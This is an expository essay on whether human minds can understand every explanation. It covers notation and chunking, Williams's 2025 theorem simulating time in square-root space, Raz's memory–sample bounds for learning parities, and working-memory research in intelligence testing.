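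The record of past successes is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only theories that people came to understand, such as curved space-time. Theories that human minds cannot form would be missing from it, however many there were. Boudry and colleagues admit they can't rule out an abrupt end to inquiry, and Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted only McGinn's argument, not his conclusion.

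### Following the steps and understanding the result

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that Einstein took the important results from the page back into his head and reasoned further with them, which someone who only follows written instructions doesn't do.

Another commenter mentions the Ackermann function, which is defined by three short rules but grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could in principle calculate the value for 5 and 5, but this would have little to do with understanding it. In a third example, a kindergarten child learns to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false. The child could then carry out any computation, including one from semiconductor physics,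 but would have no idea what it was for and could not work out a forgotten step.

These examples suggest that practical signs of understanding a method include being able to say why each step is there, connect the method to other things one knows, and rebuild it after forgetting part of it. Universality guarantees only that a person can carry out the steps.

Part of the difficulty may be the size of working memory. Suppose an idea consists of seven parts and the relations between them, and a person can keep only four things in mind. Paper can hold all seven parts, but the person can still think about only four at a time. They can compare the parts two at a time, writing down each result, until they have covered all 21 pairs. If a relation involves more than two parts, they can break it into smaller steps and write down the intermediate results. In this way they can *check* the whole idea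 without ever having all of it in mind.

Finding the idea may be harder. Boudry and colleagues note that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that a result is wrong before calculating it. They call such intuitions vital for research beyond the textbook examples. This is hard to reconcile with Vlerick and Boudry's earlier view that an intuitive grasp is irrelevant to whether people can have a theory. A person with unlimited time could perhaps do without intuition by testing one written hypothesis after another, provided they could write down the right one. Within a lifetime, a lack of intuition could easily stop them from finding it.

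### Chunking and notation

Even a small working memory can hold a lot if each item stands for several others. Psychologists call this *chunking*. The letters C, I, A, F, B, I are six items to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations and two to someone who does. Good notation has a similar effect. In 27 × 16, for example, the digit 2 stands for twenty.

Multiplying 27 by 16 in ordinary positional numerals takes four products of single digits: 6 × 7, 6 × 2, 1 × 7 and 1 × 2. Each digit's position shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds, so the person needs to keep only two digits and a carried number in mind. The two rows, 162 and 270, add up to 432.

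In Roman numerals, the same problem is XXVII × XVI. Multiplying every symbol in one number by every symbol in the other takes 5 × 3 = 15 products. X times X is C, X times V is L, V times V is XXV, and so on. Together the products contain 17 symbols: two Cs, three Ls, six Xs, four Vs and two Is. The person exchanges the four Vs for two Xs, then five of the eight Xs for an L, then the four Ls for two Cs. This leaves CCCCXXXII, or 432. The difference grows with longer numerals. Multiplying 1888 by itself takes 16 products of digits, but 169 products of Roman symbols, because 1888 is MDCCCLXXXVIII.

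Like the quick way of finding Fibonacci numbers, the better notation saves steps without changing which answers a person can reach in principle. It also makes some calculations possible without paper, since few people could keep 17 symbols in their heads.

A practised user of Roman numerals could reduce the 15 products to four by treating XX and VII as single units, but would have to memorise the products of all such units, as schoolchildren memorise the multiplication table. Chunking therefore uses more of the long-term store to save room in the working store.

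The use of symbols also weakens the argument that understanding requires holding every part in mind at once. People understand the number 432 without picturing 432 separate objects. If a mathematician can use a symbol correctly and expand it into its definition when necessary, it seems unreasonable to require more for understanding.

But chunking works only if there is a pattern and someone finds it. A random string of a hundred digits has no shorter form that a reader could learn once and use again. If some true theory were equally irregular, people could use paper to store and apply it, but paper wouldn't make it easier to understand. The right chunks might also require a concept that people can't form, and then McGinn's objection would apply again.

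### What each side would have to show

The brain's universality is not enough to support Deutsch's argument. He would also have to show that every explanation breaks down into steps that fit in human working memory, that a person who has followed the steps can then use and extend the explanation, and that people can form whatever hypotheses they need.

Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who declares something a mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to a solution, which hardly anyone could prove. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observes that stating a supposedly unanswerable question precisely is a first step towards answering it.

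There could still be strong evidence for a mystery without a proof. Chomsky suggests that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple. Suppose such an intelligence had a theory that made excellent predictions, and generations of people failed to learn it in any notation anyone could devise. This would be good evidence that representational structure was the limit, especially if people with larger working memories did no better. If people did learn the theory, the supposed mystery would turn out to be what Chomsky calls a problem.

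A recent AI proof offers a similar case. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, links to a Smithsonian article on the 17-million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it. They could check every line and still be unable to explain why the hypothesis is true. If mathematicians find concepts that reduce the proof to something they can teach, its length will have been the obstacle. If they never do, it will be hard to tell whether they lack the right concepts or no shorter proof exists.

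## How little memory a long computation needs: Williams's 2025 theorem

In Deutsch's argument, people can use as much paper as they want. Real notebooks and computers have limited room, so it matters how much storage a long calculation needs. It may need much less than its length suggests, because a machine can erase a square of tape and write there again, but it can't reuse time. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, call space, meaning memory, "a reusable resource" for this reason. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that long computations need far less memory than computer scientists had commonly believed.

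### The longest run that a fixed memory allows

A machine with fixed rules, *s* bits of storage and no outside input can be in at most 2^*s* different states, so it must halt or start repeating itself within 2^*s* steps, however fast it runs. With 100 bits, it could run for trillions of years at a billion steps a second before reaching that limit. With a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, 2^*s* has about 301 million digits, so the limit never matters in practice.

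The bound also means that a machine that halts after *t* steps must have at least log *t* bits of memory (logarithms here are to base 2), which is 40 bits for a trillion steps. It can't use many more than *t* cells, because it can write to only a few cells per step. A trillion-step run therefore needs somewhere between 40 bits and a few trillion cells of memory.

### From t / log t to the square root

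The obvious way to run a long computation can need memory near the top of that range, so it's natural to expect a high answer. Suppose a circuit has a billion logic gates, each of which combines the results of two earlier gates. This method goes through the gates in order and writes down every result. According to *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), notes on one of Williams's talks, a tenth of the gates in some circuits might need values before the rest can begin. Someone working in order would then have to store a hundred million results.

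In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that a computation of *t* steps never needs more than about *t* / log *t* cells. Their theorem and Williams's both concern multitape Turing machines, which have a fixed number of tapes, each with its own head that moves at most one square per step. The 1975 theorem remained the best general result for these machines for fifty years, and some researchers built on the assumption that nobody could improve it much. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, cites Michael Sipser, who showed in 1986 that if some problems needed nearly as much memory as time, a large class of randomized algorithms could work without randomness.

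Williams disproved that assumption by showing that O(√(*t* log *t*)) cells are enough, where the O means "up to a constant factor". For a trillion steps log *t* is about 39.9, so if one ignores the constants, the two results give

- *t* / log *t* = 10^12 / 39.9 ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 cells
- √(*t* log *t*) = √(39.9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 cells.

The new figure is about 4,000 times smaller. For 10^18 steps it would be about two million times smaller.

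### Cutting the run into blocks

Williams's method never stores the whole tape. It divides the run into blocks of *b* steps and each tape into stretches of *b* squares. A run of a trillion steps, with *b* equal to 6.3 million, has about 160,000 blocks. A head can't move more than *b* squares in *b* steps, so during one block it visits at most two neighbouring stretches of its tape.

To work out what happened in a block, the simulator needs the machine's inner state and head positions at the end of the previous block. It also needs the contents of the few stretches of tape that the heads visit, as they stood after the last block that changed them. Suppose that in the final block one head is on a stretch it last visited in block 90,210. The simulator then needs the results of block 90,210, the block just before the final one, and perhaps a few more for the other tapes, but not the remaining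 160,000 or so.

Each of those results depends on a few earlier ones in the same way, and so on back to the input and the blank tape. These dependencies form a tree with the final block, which contains the answer, at its root. Each leaf has a string of *b* bits, and each fork has a rule for combining the strings of its children. Computer scientists call the task of finding the string at the root *tree evaluation*. The same block can appear on many branches, as the 28th Fibonacci number does in plain recursion, and the simulator recomputes it each time. The full tree can therefore be enormously larger than the original run. But the simulator never writes it down, and only keeps track of the path from the root to the fork it is working on.

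The tree depends on where the heads move, which the simulator can't determine without simulating the run. Williams solves this by having the simulator try every possible list of head movements, one of which must be correct. Each list specifies whether each head moves to the next stretch on the left or right, or stays where it is, at the end of each block. (Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant invented a rearrangement of the machine that ensures heads change stretches only between blocks.) The simulator writes down one list and evaluates the resulting tree. If a head moves differently from the list, that block's result becomes FAIL, which passes up to the root, and the simulator reuses the same memory to try the next list.

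So far, this has saved no memory. The usual way to evaluate a tree is to work through one branch at a time, storing the results found at each level until the rest are ready. The tree can have *t*/*b* levels, and each result takes about *b* bits, so this method needs about *t* bits.

### Reusing memory that is already full

The memory saving comes from an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It adds each result to a register that already holds something else and later subtracts it, so the result doesn't need its own space.

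Multiplication is a simple example of the idea. Suppose that the rule at a fork is to multiply the children's values, which are 3 and 4. Registers A and B hold 5 and 7, which the algorithm still needs higher up the tree. It can add a child's value to a register or subtract it, but has no room to write the value separately. It collects the answer in a third register, R, by adding or subtracting the product of A and B at four points:

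| Operation | A | B | Change to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | none |
| Add the first child's value to A and the second's to B | 8 | 11 | + 88 |
| Subtract the second child's value from B | 8 | 7 | − 56 |
| Subtract the first child's value from A | 5 | 7 | + 35 |
| Add the second child's value to B again | 5 | 11 | − 55 |
| Subtract it again | 5 | 7 | none |

R has changed by 88 − 56 + 35 − 55 = 12, which is 3 × 4, and A and B are back to 5 and 7. R would change by the same amount whatever A and B held at the start, because their old contents cancel out.

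Cook and Mertz extend this to any rule by writing the rule as a polynomial, a formula made of additions and multiplications. The algorithm multiplies the old contents of the registers by one factor after another, each time adding the children's values and evaluating the polynomial. The factors are chosen so that the old contents cancel in the sum of the results. All levels of the tree can therefore share the same few registers of about *b* bits each. At each level the algorithm only needs to store which factor and which child it has reached, which takes about log *b* bits instead of *b*.

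This saves memory but takes longer. The table includes six additions or subtractions of a child's value, and the algorithm recomputes that value each time, whereas the usual method computes each child's value once. In a tree with ten levels of forks, the algorithm visits leaves 6^10, or about 60 million, times instead of 1,024.

### Why the answer is a square root

The simulator needs about *b* cells for the registers and (*t*/*b*) × log *b* for its notes on the path. Longer blocks require bigger registers but fewer levels. For a trillion steps, again ignoring constants, the totals are:

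| Block length *b* | Registers | Notes on the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 million | 21 million |
| 6.3 million | 6.3 million | 3.6 million | 9.9 million |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 30,000 | 1 billion |

The total is close to its lowest when the two parts are about equal, which happens when *b*² is about *t* log *b*. Since log *b* is then roughly half of log *t*, *b* is about √(*t* log *t*), up to a constant factor. The list of guesses adds only a few more symbols per block. If someone found a way to evaluate trees with a constant number of bits per level, the logarithm would disappear and the bound would be √*t*, or a million cells for this run.

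### The price in running time

The polynomials make the simulation extremely slow. Williams notes that evaluating one of them at a single point takes time exponential in *b*, and Henzinger and colleagues give the whole simulation's running time as 2^O(√(*t* log *t*)). At a billion steps per second, the original trillion-step run takes about 17 minutes. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, simulating it takes a number of steps with about 1.9 million digits. This is close to the longest the simulation could run in so little memory, because a machine with *s* bits can't run for more than 2^*s* steps without repeating a state.

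Anyone whose trillion-step program runs out of memory is better off buying more, because making do with less would take too long. *Space Saver* (Springer, 2025), in *Scientific American*, concludes that the real constraint on computers may be not how much memory they have but "how wisely we use it". That would be true only if running time didn't matter.

The extra time also helps only if the program changes. Suppose a program uses a billion memory cells and the machine has only twenty million. Running the same program for longer, or on a faster processor, will not help, because it will still run out of memory at the same point. If the simulator replaces the program, and twenty million cells are enough for it once the constants are included, the machine will eventually get the answer. So in principle speed can make up for a great deal of missing memory, but only with a program designed to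 save memory, which takes vastly longer to run.

Nobody has shown that saving memory has to take this much extra time. Williams asked whether a simulation could save less memory but run faster, and gave one reason to expect difficulty. A fast enough way to evaluate polynomials of a certain kind would disprove the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the ordinary exponential time hypothesis is false. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so it is false too, and Williams's reason for doubt no longer applies. But this doesn't by itself provide a faster simulation.

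Henzinger and colleagues found a different tradeoff. Their simulator needs only about √*t* cells of its own and 2^O(√*t*) time if it can also borrow a very large memory that already holds other data, which it must restore afterward. For the trillion-step run, this reduces the exponent from about six million to about one million, a huge improvement that still leaves the simulation far too slow to run in practice.

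### Linear memory and quadratic time

The theorem also shows that some problems need a lot of time even though they need little memory. A theorem from 1965 shows that some problems can be solved in *n* cells, where *n* is the length of the input, but not in substantially fewer. If a machine could solve all of these problems in *n*^1.9 steps, Williams's simulator could solve them in about √(*n*^1.9 × log *n*) cells, which is *n*^0.95 × √(log *n*). For large *n* this is much less than *n*, which contradicts the 1965 theorem. Some of these problems must therefore take more than *n*^1.9 steps, and the same argument works for any exponent below 2.

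One such problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, halts without using more than *k* cells, where the question is about *k* symbols long. Before 2025, the best general lower bounds for problems solvable in linear memory were only about *n* log *n* steps. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 20 million steps, compared with a trillion for *n*².

This is a small step towards settling P versus PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*^5, and PSPACE is the class it can solve with memory limited in the same way. Everything in P is also in PSPACE, since a machine can't fill many more cells than it takes steps. Almost everyone believes that PSPACE is larger, but proving it would require showing that some problem in PSPACE takes more steps than any fixed power of *n*,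 not only the powers below *n*². A proof that *t* steps fit in *t*^0.1 cells, *t*^0.01 cells and so on, for every positive exponent, would be enough to show this.

The obvious way to get there is to apply the method again inside each block, but Williams points out that the simulator has to evaluate a polynomial for each block as well as run the block, and nobody knows how to do that in so little space. A proof that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check quickly, would also show that P differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to resolve P versus NP soon.

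### Results since 2025

Circuits allow about the same square-root saving in memory as Turing machines. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, turned circuits into trees without going through Turing machines, and showed that about √(*s* log *s*) cells are enough to evaluate a circuit of *s* gates. For the billion-gate circuit, that is about 170,000 cells, ignoring constant factors.

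Ordinary computers are harder to simulate in little memory, because they can jump to any memory address in one step. A block of a million steps could use a million scattered addresses, each last changed in a different earlier block, so its result could depend on far too many other blocks. OpenAI avoided this problem in a September 2026 manuscript, described by Henzinger and colleagues, that simulates *t* steps of a one-tape machine in about *t*^(2/5) cells. The previous record, from 1968, was √*t*. A one-tape machine can imitate *t* steps of an ordinary computer in about *t*² steps, so the ordinary computer can be simulated in about (*t*²)^(2/5) = *t*^(4/5) cells. These figures leave out powers of log *t*. This was the first simulation of ordinary computers to save more than logarithmic factors. The manuscript was one of 722 released together, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More*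 (2026) observes that none of them brings a solution to P versus NP any closer.

Randomness causes a different problem, because Williams's simulator works out the same block many times and would need the same coin tosses each time. Storing those tosses could take *t* bits. Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) avoids storing them by counting how many sequences of tosses would lead the machine to accept. The saving is modest, since a trillion steps with coin tosses still need about 1.6 × 10^11 cells, ignoring constants, or about a sixth of the trillion that storing the tosses could take.

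### What carries over to minds

Williams's theorem shows that a conclusion which takes a very long chain of reasoning does not necessarily need a very large store. Someone who writes one symbol a second, eight hours a day for forty years, carries out about 420 million steps. At 2,000 symbols a page, a record of every step would fill 210,000 pages. Under the square-root formula, about 110,000 symbols, or 55 pages, would be enough. But the reasoner would then need a number of steps with about 33,000 digits, so in practice it would be much better to use the 210,000 pages.

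The formula bounds the memory needed in the worst case, and particular problems may need far less. The pencil method for Fibonacci numbers keeps only the last two numbers, and it is also faster than plain recursion. For a problem someone wants to solve, a clever method like this is much more useful than the general simulation.

Human memory is also badly suited to Cook and Mertz's trick, which works only if the registers keep their contents exactly. Suppose B fades from 11 to 10 just after the first product. R will then change by 88 − 48 + 30 − 50 = 20 instead of 12, and B will end at 6 instead of 7, which corrupts the value it was storing for the rest of the tree. A person could guard against this by writing everything down twice and checking it, but that would take more paper.

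Even a mind with perfect memory could use recomputation only for things it can reproduce. Williams's simulator rereads the input every time it reaches a leaf that depends on the input. A person can reread a page of a book but can't hear an unrecorded conversation again, and a learner that sees each example only once can't return to an earlier one.

The theorem also doesn't help anyone find the program. Its own history shows how hard finding a program can be. Researchers originally proposed tree evaluation as a problem they expected to need a lot of memory, and the idea of cutting a run into blocks dates from 1975. Williams thinks it fortunate that Cook and Mertz found their algorithm before anyone connected the two. Otherwise, he writes, he and other researchers would probably have taken the connection as a sign that tree evaluation could not be done in so little memory, and might have given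 up trying.

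## A learner that cannot remember its data: the parity problem

Unlike Williams's simulator, many learners can't reread their input and have only what they stored. Raz (2016) points out in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that most results about time and memory assume that the input is "stored for free". Raz proved that when the input isn't stored this way, a learner with too little memory can need an astronomical number of examples, however fast it computes.

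### The hidden string

The problem is to find a hidden string of *n* bits. Each example names a random subset of the positions, chosen by tossing a coin for every position, and gives the *parity* of the hidden bits there, meaning whether they add up to an odd or an even number. Suppose the string has four bits and these examples arrive:

| Positions | Sum of the hidden bits there |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Odd |
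| 1 and 3 | Even |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Even |
| 1 and 4 | Even |

Adding the first two examples counts bit 1 twice, which doesn't affect the parity, so bits 2 and 3 have an odd sum. The third example then shows that bit 4 is 1. The fourth shows that bit 1 is 1, the first shows that bit 2 is 0, and the second shows that bit 3 is 1, so the string is 1011.

Each of these examples halves the number of possible strings, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. A learner that has forgotten the first example can't tell 1011 from 0000, because both fit the other three.

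### Two ways to learn it

One learner stores the examples and solves them as equations, as above, using a method called elimination. For *n* = 1,000, it needs about 1,002 random examples on average, because a few are already implied by earlier ones. Each takes 1,001 bits to store, so the total is about a million bits. Another version uses less memory by simplifying the equations as they arrive. After *k* examples that add new information, it has *k* equations, each expressing one hidden bit in terms of the *n* − *k* bits still unknown. Storing them takes about *k* × (*n* − *k*) bits, which peaks halfway through at *n*²/4, or 250,000 bits.

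Another learner stores a single candidate string and tests it on new examples. A wrong candidate fails half the time, so rejecting it takes two examples on average. But there are 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. The learner can't improve its candidate gradually either, because one with 999 correct bits fails as often as one with 500.

| Learner, for *n* = 1,000 | Memory in bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
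| Stores every example | 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| Rewrites the equations as they arrive | 250,000 | About 1,000 |
| Tests one candidate at a time | A little over 1,000 | About 10^301 |

### Raz's theorem

Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager (2016) conjectured in *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries* that no compromise between memory and number of examples exists, and Raz proved it. With fewer than *n*²/25 bits of memory, any learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. For *n* = 1,000 the threshold is 40,000 bits, so a learner with 30,000 bits could not make do with a few million examples.

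The theorem does not cover memory sizes between 40,000 and 250,000 bits. Steinhardt and colleagues conjecture that a learner needs exponentially many examples if its memory is any fixed fraction of *n*² below *n*²/4. Raz describes a way to use fewer than 250,000 bits. The learner ignores every example that includes any of the last 250 positions and solves for the other 750 bits first. This takes about 141,000 bits of memory, but only one example in 2^250 (about 10^75) is usable.

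### Why a small memory fails

We can start with a learner that stores only equations. Each example adds at most one equation to its list, so at some point before it reaches the answer, it must hold 200 independent equations. An arbitrary list of 200 takes about 160,000 bits. A learner with 40,000 bits can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible lists, so it can succeed only if the examples lead it to one of those.

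To reach any one list in that selection, the learner's knowledge must come to overlap with it one equation at a time, in 200 steps. An example increases the overlap only if combining it with something the learner remembers gives an equation that follows from the target list. The learner can form at most 2^200 combinations from what it remembers, and 2^200 equations follow from the target list. Since there are 2^1000 possible examples, the chance that an example increases the overlap is at most 2^200 × 2^200 / 2^1000 = 2^−600. This bound halves each time the overlap grows, and the bounds for all 200 steps multiply to about 2^−140,000.

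A real learner could store things other than equations, such as running totals. The hardest part of Raz's proof converts any learner into one that keeps lists of equations, which multiplies the number of memory states by about 2^90,000. With 40,000 bits of memory, there are then about 2^130,000 lists, and the learner has a 2^−140,000 chance of reaching each one, so it will almost certainly reach none of them. With 50,000 bits there would be about 2^140,000 lists, enough to cancel out that small chance, and the argument would fail.

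This estimate leaves out the number of examples, and each additional example is another chance to hit a list. For *n* = 1,000 and 40,000 bits, the proof can rule out success only up to roughly 100,000 examples. For *n* = 10,000 and four million bits, the figure is about 10^50. The theorem describes how fast the requirement grows, so 40,000 bits illustrates the formula and is not a sharp limit for *n* = 1,000.

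### Faster learners and larger teams

Raz's theorem limits only the learner's memory and the number of examples. *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities* (Kol, Raz and Tal, 2016) explains that the theorem allows the learner unlimited computing power. A learner that receives one example per second gains nothing from a faster processor once it can process each example before the next arrives, because it has nothing useful to compute while it waits.

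Receiving examples faster would only slightly help the learner that tests candidates. At a million times the rate, it could find strings about 20 bits longer in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million. At a billion examples per second, it would need 40 trillion years to find a 100-bit string. A learner with little more than a kilobyte of memory could find the same string from about 102 examples.

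Adding learners doesn't make up for limited memory either, if they can't communicate enough. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a team whose members each have their own examples and can broadcast a limited number of bits to the others. For *n* = 1,000, four members with 250 examples each would have a decent chance of finding the string if they could share everything. If each can broadcast only 250 bits, a reliable team needs at least 4 × 10^17 members, by their formula. With 1,000 bits each, a number of members proportional to *n* is enough.

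### Sparse, noisy and more complicated rules

Learning something can take far more memory than storing it. Kol and colleagues studied *sparse* parities, in which only *l* of the *n* hidden bits are 1. They showed that a learner needs either on the order of *n* × *l* bits of memory or a number of examples exponential in *l*. A string with 20 ones among 1,000 positions takes only 138 bits to write down, whereas *n* × *l* is 20,000. Similar bounds hold for decision trees, which classify things by a series of yes-or-no questions, because a decision tree can express a sparse parity.

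The learner needs more memory when some of the answers are wrong. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (Garg, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) shows that if each answer is right with probability 1/2 + *ε*, the learner needs either memory of the order of *n*²/*ε* or exponentially many examples. If 40% of the answers are wrong, *ε* is 0.1 and the memory bound is ten times *n*², up to a constant. A simple method uses about *n*²/*ε*² bits, and Garg and colleagues conjecture that no method can do much better.

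Noise also makes speed matter, because a learner with enough memory and examples could still run out of time. The simple method needs few examples, but it checks all 2^*n* candidates against them. Even the best known algorithm takes about 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps, ignoring constants.

The same pattern holds for rules other than parity. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (Beame, Oveis Gharan and Yang, 2017) proves it for polynomials over bits. A quadratic formula in 100 variables has 5,050 coefficients, and learning them takes either on the order of 100 × 5,050 bits of memory or a number of examples exponential in the number of variables. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal) proves a general version for problems in which nearly every example splits any large set of candidate rules about in half.

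### Reading the data again

Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, proved that the memory threshold still grows as *n*² when the learner can go through the same examples any fixed number of times, always in the same order. Machine-learning programs usually make several passes over their training data, and Wu, in *Tight time-space lower bound for constant-pass learning*, presents the result as showing that a few such passes can't replace memory. The theorem is much weaker for realistic sizes. For three passes, the threshold it establishes is *n*² divided by a constant times 10^54, which is too small to show what three passes could do for a 1,000-bit string.

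Making many passes over the data does reduce the memory needed. Lyu and colleagues give a method that makes *q* passes and needs memory of the order of *n*²/log *q*, so going from a thousand passes to a million only halves the memory. The method divides the equations into blocks and recomputes intermediate results from the data instead of storing them, much as plain recursion recomputes Fibonacci numbers. By contrast, for some calculations with a known program, such as multiplying a fixed matrix by a list of numbers, halving the memory requires only about twice as many reads, according to *Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Matrix Problems* (2024).

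With about *n*^(log *n*) passes, a learner can learn a parity using memory proportional to *n*. For *n* = 1,000 that is roughly 10^30 passes, ignoring constants, which is far fewer than 10^301 but still hopeless in practice. Steinhardt and colleagues had conjectured that even a learner with all its examples in read-only storage would need about *n*² bits of working memory or exponentially many look-ups. The method with *n*^(log *n*) passes appears to refute this, because that number grows more slowly than any exponential. The exponential requirement in Raz's theorem therefore depends on the learner being unable to reread its examples. New examples are just as informative as old ones, but the learner can't use them to recompute a discarded result that it got from the old ones.

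Some problems have a gentler tradeoff between memory and data. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (Brown, Bun and Smith, 2022) studies learners that see each example once and may make some errors. *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends those bounds to repeated passes over the same examples. If each example has 1,000 bits and the best rule also takes 1,000 bits to write down, one pass over 1,000 examples requires on the order of a million bits of memory. With ten passes, or with one pass over 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 100,000 bits. In the formula for the bound, rereading old examples reduces the memory required no more than reading the same number of new ones.

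The tradeoff is also gradual if the learner sees the hidden bits themselves, one random position at a time, and only has to find the parity of the whole string. It can collect the bits at 100 positions, add them up, keep the result and start on the next 100. Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy (2026), in *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model*, report that memory multiplied by the number of observations must be about *n*², ignoring logarithms, so a tenth of the memory takes about ten times as many observations. They proved the same kind of bound for deciding whether two strings are identical.

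### Choosing what to look at

A learner that could choose its own subsets could find the hidden string by asking about one position at a time, using *n* questions and *n* bits of memory. In Raz's problem, the learner has to take whatever examples arrive.

But choice does not always remove the need for memory. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, consider a search for a small region hidden inside a ball with *d* dimensions. After each guess, the learner receives a boundary through that point and finds out which side the region is on. If the region is tiny, a learner with memory proportional to *d*² needs a number of guesses proportional to *d*, for a given accuracy. With memory proportional to *d*, the number of guesses grows exponentially with a power of *d*. If the region is fairly large, extra memory does not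 help, because a simple method that stores only a few points needs as few guesses as any other.

### Problems that need little memory

Parity is an extreme case because no single example, and no average over many, indicates the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses it as the standard example of how "averages can miss constraints encoded in individual samples". A learner can keep an average by storing only a running total and a count. But in the parity problem, the examples that include position 7 are odd about half the time whether the hidden bit there is 0 or 1, unless that bit is the only 1 in the hidden string.

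When averages do reveal the answer, a learner needs little memory. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if a learner can find a rule from a moderate number of approximate averages, it can also do so with little more memory than it takes to write the rule down. For example, predicting a quantity from *n* measurements when only *k* of them matter takes memory proportional to *k*, apart from powers of log *n*, although their general method may take a very long time to compute. They suggest, as an intuition, that nearly all human learning has little memory overhead, since people reduce millions of pixels to something like "a persimmon". This is plausible for recognising fruit, but it may not hold for someone working out a scientific theory from scattered observations.

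Parity becomes easy to learn if the examples are simple enough. Beame and colleagues note that when each example shows only one position, memory proportional to *n* is enough, and the learner only has to wait until every position has appeared. For *n* = 1,000, this takes about 7,500 examples on average.

External memory also removes the difficulty. The million bits that elimination needs would fit on about 500 pages, at 2,000 symbols a page. Sometimes a learner can measure something again instead of recording it. A surveyor who forgets the height of a hill can return to it, and so needs to remember only where the hill is. This doesn't work for a past event such as last year's supernova, however fast the astronomer thinks.

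## Working memory, mental speed and time limits in human intelligence tests

Raz could prove that memory limits a parity learner because the problem is exactly defined. Nobody can prove anything similar about people, so psychologists give large groups tests of reasoning, memory and speed and see which scores correlate. They have also run experiments in which they changed the time limit, added to the load on people's working memory or tried to speed up their brains.

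### How psychologists measure reasoning, memory and speed

*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts. The best-known test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle in the advanced version is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight options. In a simple example, every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, and each figure has one dot in the first column, two in the second and three in the third. If the bottom row begins with a square with one dot and a triangle with two, the answer is a circle with three dots.

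*Working memory capacity* is the size of a person's working store. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes a test in which a computer briefly shows three letters, such as H, N, C, followed by an instruction such as "Add 4". The answer is L, R, G. Counting forward four letters is easy, but the person has to remember N and C while counting from H to L, and then remember L while working out the other two.

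Tests of *processing speed* are so easy that nobody would make mistakes with enough time. In the code test, for example, a key pairs each digit with a symbol, and people fill in as many symbols as they can in two minutes. In Manard, Carabin and colleagues (2014), *Age-related decline in cognitive control*, 80 young adults scored 85 on average and 80 older adults scored 58.

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. The square of the correlation is the share of variation they have in common. Scores on any single test also reflect irrelevant things, such as luck or practice at arithmetic. Psychologists therefore give several tests of each ability and estimate what those tests have in common, which they call a *latent factor*. Suppose the latent factors for memory and reasoning correlate at 0.85, and each test correlates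 at 0.7 with its own factor. One memory test and one reasoning test will correlate at only 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.42. The factors share 72% of their variation, but the two tests share only 17%.

A latent factor is a statistical summary and may not correspond to any single process in the brain. De Ribaupierre and Lecerf (2017), in *Intelligence and Cognitive Development*, cite simulations that produced a general factor of intelligence from completely independent processes.

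### The case for capacity

In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal published "Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!", a study of four large groups of US Air Force recruits. They used 15 reasoning tests and six working-memory tests, and the latent factors for reasoning and working memory correlated at 0.80 to 0.90.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews later estimates of the correlation between working memory capacity and intelligence. One analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48. Another, limited to 14 data sets with latent factors for fluid intelligence, found 0.72, with individual results ranging from 0.41 to 1.00. A reanalysis that corrected some methodological problems found 0.85. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory capacity and fluid intelligence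 share about 50–60% of their variation.

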